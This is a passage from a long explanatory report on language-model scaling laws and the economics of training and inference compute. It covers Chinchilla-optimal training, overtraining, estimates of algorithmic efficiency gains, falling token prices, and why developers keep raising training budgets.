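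Later checks have mostly supported this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever count was used. For mixture-of-experts models, *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that ten times the training compute calls for 3.5 times the compute per token and 2.9 times the tokens. The ideal ratio does depend on the training text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better data lowered it.

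### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the idea by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier, much larger model, Gopher. The two loss terms and the predicted loss in this table come from putting each model's size and amount of training data into the corrected formula.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
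| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Parameter term | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Inference compute per token (2 × N) | 5.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher's data term was more than two and a half times its parameter term, so DeepMind had made the model too large and trained it on too little text. Chinchilla's terms are nearly equal. It did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, and it uses a quarter of Gopher's compute to produce each token.

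The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is imperfect. Hoffmann and colleagues also gave Chinchilla a better training algorithm, which they report lowers the loss, and they warned that Chinchilla, trained on over four times as much text, is more likely to have seen some of the test material. They had only these two runs at that scale. Still, the corrected formula, fitted to much smaller models, gives a best size of about 72 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, very close to the size they chose for Chinchilla.

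### When a model will serve many users

The ratio of 20 minimises the cost of training only. A developer also pays for inference, and that bill grows with every user. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore minimised the lifetime total for a model of a given quality:

Lifetime compute ≈ 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × inference tokens

Suppose a developer wants Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 and expects to process 10 trillion tokens for users. It could build Chinchilla, or it could halve the parameters to 35 billion and compensate with more training text. Halving the parameters raises the parameter term from 0.081 to 0.104, so the developer would have to train the smaller model on 3.65 trillion tokens, according to the corrected formula.

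| | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 3.65 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Inference compute | 14.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Lifetime compute | 19.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 14.7 × 10²³ FLOP |

The smaller model costs 30% more to train but 26% less over its lifetime. It becomes cheaper overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, or about 3.6 billion 500-word answers, not counting the users' own text. If the product fails and the model processes only 1 trillion tokens, the larger model would have been cheaper. Developers therefore have to forecast demand before training starts in order to choose a size.

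Developers call this overtraining, meaning training on more tokens than the training budget alone would justify. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Under the formula, however, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla no matter how much text it was trained on, because its parameter term alone would exceed Chinchilla's entire penalty.

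How much compute a developer saves depends heavily on the constants. In one of Sardana and colleagues' examples, a model with 16.4 billion parameters matches one with 30 billion and saves 16% of lifetime compute over 5 trillion inference tokens. That example uses the uncorrected constants, which overstate the benefit of additional training text at that scale. With the corrected constants, the smaller model would need about 5.1 trillion training tokens instead of 3.3 trillion, and would use more compute over its lifetime than the larger one.

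Counting FLOP also understates the advantage of small models, because chips are mostly idle when generating text. Sardana and colleagues assumed that generating text uses 1% of a chip's capacity, compared with 50% for training. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter model that follows the Chinchilla rule needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

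They also tested overtraining directly, on 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters. The loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest model, the only one they trained that far. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted only to shorter runs would predict, so the savings from extreme overtraining are probably smaller than such a formula suggests. The 35-billion-parameter example, at 104 tokens per parameter, is at the edge of the range the original experiments covered.

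The case for small models grows stronger when a system makes many attempts at each problem. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed both the training and inference budgets, so a smaller model could make more attempts. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts per problem and solved 49.9% of them. The best model trained by the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters, could make about two attempts, and solved 27.3%. The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. However, every model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters. A problem also counted as solved if any attempt was right, which helps in practice only if something can pick out the right answer.

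### Diminishing returns

Returns diminish in any formula of this kind. Halving the parameter term takes 7.3 times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 6.7 times the tokens, so halving both takes about 49 times the compute. Halving both terms twice, starting from Chinchilla, would take a dense model with 3.8 trillion parameters and 62 trillion training tokens. Training it would use 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is close to Nesov's estimate of what a large training run in 2026 could use. The predicted loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.86, or by 6%, for 2,400 times Chinchilla's compute.

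That calculation extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula. After the second halving, the loss would be only 0.04 above E, and the standard error of E is 0.03. Nobody can tell from these experiments how much reducible error a frontier model has left.

A small drop in loss can accompany a large improvement in what a model can do. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, though its predicted loss was only 1.3% lower. Sardana and colleagues found that, across a broad set of tests, the same drop in loss brought a bigger gain in accuracy when the loss was already low. Long tasks can also magnify small improvements. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of such tasks, while one that does so 99.5% of the time completes 61%.

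Even with diminishing returns in loss, whether a larger run is worth its price depends on how loss relates to performance on the tasks people care about. That relation is much less regular than the scaling laws.

### Lower loss and performance on tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho collected existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. The results closely fitted a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. On some tasks, performance stays flat in small models and then rises in larger ones, so results from the small models don't predict the gain. On others, performance falls as models grow, or falls and then recovers, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts.

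One reason is that loss measures the probability a model gives to the right answer, while a multiple-choice score depends on whether that probability is higher than the probability of each wrong answer. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 2% and that of a wrong one from 3% to 6%, the loss falls but the model still chooses wrongly. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* that when models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters could look up documents, the smaller models gained more in the probability of the right answer and the larger ones gained more in accuracy.

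Much of the irregularity comes from differences in training text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that pretraining data is the main influence on how loss on one set of text carries over to loss on another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when the pretraining data stay the same, loss tracks capability even across changes in scale and model design. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a large model from the losses of its own small models trained on the same mixture of text. Comparing the losses of two companies' models is much less informative because the models are trained on different text.

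The second objection is thus right about single tasks but weaker about general ability. Sardana and colleagues found that average scores over many tests tend to rise smoothly as the loss falls, but a developer cannot use a scaling law to predict whether the next model will be able to do a particular job.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on further pretraining

Recent experiments still find gains from more parameters and more text. Singh and colleagues fitted a Chinchilla-type formula to results on nine sets of questions and found that performance improved smoothly as either quantity rose, with diminishing returns in both. When they predicted results for a model size left out of the fit, the average error ranged from 5% on a test of completing everyday descriptions to 24% on science questions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, in which the effects of parameters and data depend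 on each other. On one collection of training runs, it cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds, but for predictions farthest from the fitted data it was barely more accurate than Chinchilla's formula.

These experiments are tiny by the standards of the leading developers. Wan and colleagues' largest runs used 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a three-millionth of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. At the frontier, the evidence comes mostly from products. The disappointing GPT-4.5 is evidence against further pretraining and GPT-6 Astra is evidence for it, but neither isolates the effect of pretraining, because OpenAI has not published either model's compute or loss.

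The limited supply of text is a more concrete reason for doubt. The 62 trillion tokens in the calculation above are about four times what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, and Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. Developers can get more out of the text they have by selecting it more carefully. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites many studies that found large amounts of redundant text in training collections. But the formula treats all tokens as equally useful, so a developer that has already used its best text should expect less from the next trillion tokens than the formula predicts.

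On this evidence, added pretraining very probably still lowers the loss. It is much less certain to be the best way to spend the next dollar, because developers now have two other uses for compute.

### Post-training and longer reasoning

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining but can greatly improve a model's performance. In Roberts and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised the best small model's success rate on a set of science questions from 1.2% to 66.8%. Before fine-tuning, the model had probably seldom produced answers in the form the test required, since six passes through a training set could hardly have taught it that much science. The best models trained by the Chinchilla rule rose from 0.2% to 57.6%, so fine-tuning also narrowed the relative gap between models that had been pretrained differently.

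The large gains that Epoch AI estimated for reasoning training came when post-training still used very little compute. They also depend on having enough problems with checkable answers, so they should be largest in fields such as mathematics and programming.

A developer pays for both kinds of training once, and every later answer benefits. Longer reasoning at inference adds to the cost of each question. A system can make several separate attempts, revise one answer repeatedly, or use a model that has learned to write out more reasoning when a problem is harder. For separate attempts the arithmetic is simple. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

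1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 10% chance of success, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 50 tries give 99.5%. Fifty tries with a 35-billion-parameter model take as much compute as one try with a dense 1.75-trillion-parameter model.

Real gains from repeated attempts are smaller, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems 20% of the time and the other half never. Its average is still 10%, but ten tries at each problem solve only about 45% of the set. More attempts won't solve the hard half. Only better training, or tools such as a search engine, can help with those problems. The same limit applies to obscure facts that a model never stored.

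## What "more efficient" means, and how fast efficiency has improved

Developers also try to get the same results with fewer resources, and there are three ways to measure their success. Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of capability. The price of a fixed capability is what a user pays for a model to complete a given set of tasks to a given standard. It depends on the price per token and how many tokens the model uses. Capability per parameter is how well a model performs for its size.

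One decision can raise some of these measures and lower another. The overtrained 35-billion-parameter model in the previous section matched a 70-billion-parameter model but took 30% more compute to train. Its training efficiency was therefore lower, but it had twice the capability per parameter and needed half the compute for each token. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI efficiency is improving comes from comparing estimates of different quantities.

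### How distillation, lower precision and better data save compute

In ordinary pretraining, the text shows a model only which token came next. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a finished model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token. After "She opened the", a teacher might give 30% to "door", 10% to "window" and almost nothing to "seventeen". The student learns from one example what it would otherwise need many to learn. A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can instead train the student on text the teacher generates, including its step-by-step reasoning.

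Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. Estimates of training efficiency usually count only the student's compute, which makes a distilled model look like a large advance in training methods. Distillation also helps developers match existing capabilities more than it helps them reach new ones.

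Lower-precision arithmetic saves memory and time. A developer can store each parameter in 16 bits, or in 8 or 4. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software typically divides the parameters into small blocks, stores a scale factor for each block, and rounds each parameter to the nearest available value. The rounding adds small errors, but a 4-bit model takes up about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, and a chip that spends most of its time reading parameters can produce tokens up to four times as fast. The number of operations stays the same, so this saving lowers prices but doesn't appear in efficiency estimates that count FLOP. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that a parameter can't be stored in less than one bit, which limits the saving from a 16-bit start to at most 16-fold.

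Training can use lower precision too. In mixed-precision training, the chips do most multiplications in a fast, coarse format and use a finer one for the running totals, where rounding errors would build up. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons why DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train and Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precision, because Llama also uses eleven times as many parameters on each token.

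Better data saves compute because a model learns more from each token. Developers remove duplicates and junk, favour educational text, and use models to write new examples. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of text collections by a team that claimed a tenfold saving for its own new collection. Most of the older web collections the team compared were within a factor of three of one another.

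Byrnes uses a small model called nanochat to show how such savings combine. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall over seven years could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the hardware better and 8 from better data. This breakdown is a guess, although the total is well supported. A large share for data is plausible because GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational pages.

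### Estimates of training efficiency

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models, going back to 2012, and fitted a statistical model that explains each one's loss by its parameters, its training data and its date. The effect of the date, once size and data are accounted for, is their measure of progress. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A halving time converts into a yearly factor like this:

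Yearly factor = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

A halving time of 8 months gives a yearly efficiency gain of 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times. The ends of the interval give 5.3 and 1.8 times. At the 8-month rate, a developer who waits a year can reach the same loss with a little over a third of the compute, and one who waits two years can reach it with an eighth.

Epoch AI's survey of the evidence also lists a much higher estimate, based on models released from 2023 to 2025. For each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of about ten benchmarks, the estimate uses the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate at which the compute needed for that score fell. The median across all scores was a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted towards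 the better-documented scores was nearly 60-fold. At those rates, a developer would need 1/256 or about 1/3,600 of the original compute after two years, instead of an eighth.

Part of the gap comes from what each estimate measures. Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, using its loss. The higher estimate uses benchmark scores, which also rise with post-training, data chosen to suit the benchmarks, and distillation from earlier models. It measures how fast developers match a capability that someone has already demonstrated. The two estimates also cover different years, so some of the gap may reflect faster progress in the later period.

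The higher estimate also includes savings in training compute that come from longer reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens at a similar price per token, so some of the cost had moved from training to inference.

Small samples make estimates of the yearly rate very noisy. With only a few record-holders at each score, the estimated rate was about 2-fold a year for one score and 30,000-fold for another. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

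A critic of the higher estimate objected that it was high because of two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for less efficient methods, and a rival can match such a model with much less. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, a difference too large to come from a week of progress in methods. But when the analysis was rerun without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the average fell only from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The estimate's author acknowledged a related weakness, which is that the data leave out closed models without good estimates of training compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute,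 so including it would make the decline at that score look slower. The critic agreed, but expected such gaps usually to make the estimate too low. The critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the following year, well above 2.8.

The lower estimate is also uncertain, partly because Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could greatly bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval around the central estimate of about 3-fold a year is 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the later survey, now guesses that the true rate, including gains from post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

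### How the gains depend on scale

A tenfold yearly gain compounds to a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models don't look different enough to explain that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a partial explanation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers with individual improvements removed and measured how much extra compute each model then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain over older designs, but the improvements gave only a 7.9-fold gain when combined.

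The switch to the transformer behaved differently from the rest. It replaced the LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. The team extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Reduction in training compute |
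|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Change from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements studied | 2.6-fold |
| Combined | about 3,360-fold |

At Ho and colleagues' rate, efficiency would have improved about 22,000-fold over the same period, 6.5 times the reconstructed gain. Better data, or improvements the team did not test, could explain the difference. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be about 20-fold.

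If this is right, much of the measured progress came from applying two old ideas at larger scale. Byrnes imagines that transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10 × N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, with nothing invented in between. Ho and colleagues' method would still record a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The measured rate also depends on which architecture is the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over dense transformers.

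Efficiency might therefore improve more slowly if training budgets stopped growing. Some gains would continue, since Sanderson and colleagues found that improvements that work at any scale gave compute savings of up to 3.5-fold even in very small models. The effect of laws that set duties by training compute also depends on how much of the gain is available to small developers.

The evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale is suggestive but limited. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning. Epoch AI adds that models improved a lot in the year before its survey with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

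### The price of a fixed capability

Users care more about what a model costs to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The paper calculates the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying archived token prices, from April 2024 onwards, by the number of tokens each model used. It then estimates the trend using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The estimate rests on 138 prices from 93 models for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but on only 21 prices for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The SWE-bench data are too sparse to rule out no progress at all.

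Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins lower prices even if models don't improve. Looking only at open-weight models helps isolate the technical part, because any company can host them, which leaves less room for a markup. For these models, dividing out the fall in hardware prices left a gain of about 3-fold a year from better algorithms. Because the factors multiply, hardware and competition would account for the remaining 1.7- to 3.3-fold.

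The rate depended strongly on performance. On the science questions, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Earlier work by Epoch AI had found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, partly because it measured the price per token. A newer model may cost less per token but generate many more tokens, so the price per token can fall faster than the cost of answering a question. *The Price of Progress* also leaves out the first price cuts of 2023 and covers many more models per benchmark.

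Newer models can also match an older model's performance with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

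The 3-fold figure for algorithms is close to the 2.8-fold figure for training compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has guessed a similar figure of about 4-fold a year. Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence because the three figures measure different things.

Byrnes thinks Ho and colleagues' figure mostly reflects the growing advantage of transformers at scale. Amodei's figure probably includes some double counting. Suppose a company doubles its chips, but connecting them reduces the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore that share to 60%. Useful compute has doubled, but an analyst who credits the company with twice the compute and a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms gets a threefold improvement. The inference figure in *The Price of Progress* seems right to Byrnes, who attributes most of it to distillation. As the largest models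 improve, developers can make better small ones from them.

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. By the essay's own account, Byrnes has no experience training language models, and the estimate relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The warning about double counting doesn't depend on this estimate. Anyone who multiplies growth in chips by growth in efficiency has to check that no improvement is counted in both.

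### Capability per parameter and the densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure of capability per parameter that they call density:

Density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. The team trained small reference models and fitted a scaling law that predicts the loss on test answers from a model's size. They then fitted a second curve, with the help of larger published models, that predicts a benchmark score from the loss. Using the two curves in reverse, they could convert any model's score to a loss, and that loss to an effective parameter count. Density is the effective parameter count divided by the actual one, so a 2.4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 7-billion-parameter reference model has a density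 of 2.9.

Across 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a roughly 12-fold increase per year. For example, four months after Mistral-7B's release, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched or beat it with about a third of the parameters. Most models that developers made by distilling or pruning larger models were less dense than the originals.

Density has risen partly because developers use more compute for training. The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density just by training it on more text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula in the previous section, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens performs like a 19-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Its density is 2.7 without any improvement in method, but training it takes 15 times as much compute as training the same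 model on 1 trillion tokens. Anyone who runs the model still benefits from its smaller size.

Li's test of obscure facts also casts doubt on the law. If density doubled every 3.5 months, the figure Li uses, models of a given size should gain about 1.3 percentage points a month on the test. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, the gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Li argues that better training can fit more reasoning into the same parameters but cannot compress facts. For example, the founding year of a little-known university is one of about 500 plausible years, so any model needs about 9 bits to store it.

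This result limits what the densing law covers, but Li goes too far in calling it a falsification. Xiao and colleagues measured density mainly on reasoning, mathematics and programming, and Li accepts that those abilities can be compressed into smaller models. A small model from 2026 may reason as well as a large one from 2023 but still answer far fewer questions about obscure facts correctly, unless it can look them up.

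Some abilities can be compressed into models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and these models have improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best Intelligence Index score from a model running on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months. Storing parameters at lower precision helped make this possible. For example, Google's Gemma 4 26B, which scores 31, fits its 26 billion parameters into 14 gigabytes at about 4 bits each.

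The main estimates, converted to the same units, are:

| Estimate | What falls | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Catch-up estimate in Epoch AI's survey | Training compute for a fixed benchmark score | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's survey | All training compute for a fixed capability | 10 (2 to 50) | 3.6 months |
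| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5 to 10 | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | The same, without hardware and competition | 3 | 7.6 months |
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters for a fixed benchmark score | 12 | 3.3 months |

### Why tasks can cost more as tokens get cheaper

All these estimates hold capability fixed, but users usually move to newer models and give them longer tasks. A task costs more whenever its token use grows faster than the price per token falls.

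A 500-word answer from GPT-4 in 2023 took about 700 output tokens and cost 4.2 cents, at $60 per million tokens. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, reports that leading models now write over 100,000 output tokens for a single task in one test of office work. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million, 100,000 tokens cost $5. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs 87 cents per million, a sixty-ninth of GPT-4's price, so 100,000 tokens would cost 8.7 cents. That is still about twice the cost of the GPT-4 answer, because the task uses about 143 times as many tokens.

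Agents also read far more than they write. An agent's harness calls the model again after each step, and each time the model rereads the whole record so far. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the record grows to 100,000 tokens, but the model reads 2.55 million. At Astra's input price of $10 per million, that would cost $25.50. Developers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing the results of earlier reading. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, lists a 90% discount for stored tokens on Astra and a 25% surcharge for storing new ones. At those rates, the same reading would cost $3.70.

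Prices for the leading models have gone up as well as down. When Astra launched, its list prices were two and a half times those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would have needed 60% fewer tokens to keep the cost of a task the same. It did use fewer tokens on the Intelligence Index, but OODA Loop reports that the higher price outweighed the saving, so a task cost more than with Sol. Astra scored six points higher than Sol and matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of Fable's cost per task.

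The last few points of performance can be expensive. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its index at $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56, and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, so the extra four points cost 83% more per task. *The Price of Progress* likewise found that, although the cost of reaching any given score fell steeply over time, the cost of running benchmarks on new models stayed flat or rose because the newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

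Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while business spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. OpenAI had cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, but customers were also switching to cheaper models, and frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Because the average reflects both price cuts and changes in what people buy, it overstates how much cheaper any particular capability became.

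The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of inference will remain a burden because reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which users must pay for every time. Epoch AI replied that the burden is temporary for any given task. If building a complex piece of software costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI added that the fall could slow down, since models below some size may never make good agents and heavily distilled models do better on benchmarks than in real use.

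Both arguments can be true, because a company that always buys the newest capability pays the high price again with each release. Such a customer can predict little about its final bill from the price of a token. In September, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would like to stop counting tokens and charge businesses only for completed work.

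## Why developers pursue size and efficiency together

Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over much the same period, the most ambitious models became more expensive to train. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports both trends and offers a model that explains how they can happen at once.

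The leading developers have raised their spending several-fold a year, even though a developer that can match last year's model for a third of the price could keep the savings as profit. One reason is that cheaper tokens encourage people to use more of them. The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in *The Coal Question* (1865), observing that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption because they made coal worth burning for more purposes. But increased use does not by itself explain why developers also spend more on training models that have no users yet.

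### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues define compute efficiency as the model performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how good a model those operations produce. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Developers with the largest budgets can then reach capabilities that nobody has had before.

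The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of 1.41 a year. The previous section's lower estimate for algorithmic progress is a factor of 2.83 a year. Together, these gains make a training dollar go four times as far each year. The table shows both effects for three hypothetical developers with constant budgets. It converts each budget into today's terms, meaning what a developer would have to spend today to get an equally good model.

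| Yearly budget | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion | $64 billion | $256 billion |
| $100 million | $100 million | $400 million | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $25.6 billion |
| $10 million | $10 million | $40 million | $160 million | $640 million | $2.56 billion |

Suppose capability X would cost $2 billion to reach at today's efficiency, and a harder capability, Y, would cost $50 billion. The richest developer reaches X in year 1, the middle one in year 3, and the smallest in year 4, when X costs less than $8 million. The richest developer reaches Y in year 3, the same year the middle one reaches X.

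Suppose the richest developer takes its savings as profit, cutting its budget by three-quarters each year and training models of the same quality. In year 2 it spends $62.5 million, and the middle developer, still spending $100 million, has a better model. If the richest developer instead triples its budget each year, it reaches Y in year 2 and outspends the middle developer 90 to 1, up from 10 to 1.

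Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a ceiling, whereas the example assumes that better performance is always worth having. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a voice-controlled device with a fixed list of commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words. Followers catch up in such fields because the leader has no useful improvements left to make. Diminishing returns also shrink the leader's advantage, though less severely. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, so a constant tenfold lead in compute gives a smaller absolute advantage as everyone's loss falls.

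The example also assumes that every developer gets the same efficiency gains, which probably understates the leader's advantage. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips and probably use them more cheaply than outside customers can.

### The argument in premises

Whether a real developer should reinvest its savings in this way depends on five premises:

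1. More compute still makes models better.
2. Efficiency gains let the same budget reach further.
3. Customers and investors reward the company with the leading model.
4. If one company holds back, its rivals will build the model anyway.
5. The necessary capital and chips are available.

The argument is about incentives, so it could explain what developers do even if the result is bad for everyone else.

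### More compute, and the search for ways to use less

GPT-4.5 is the obvious evidence against the claim that more compute makes better models, but not the only evidence. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing much faster. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming the best rival models, and xAI's Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI had tried to force its way to a result: "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

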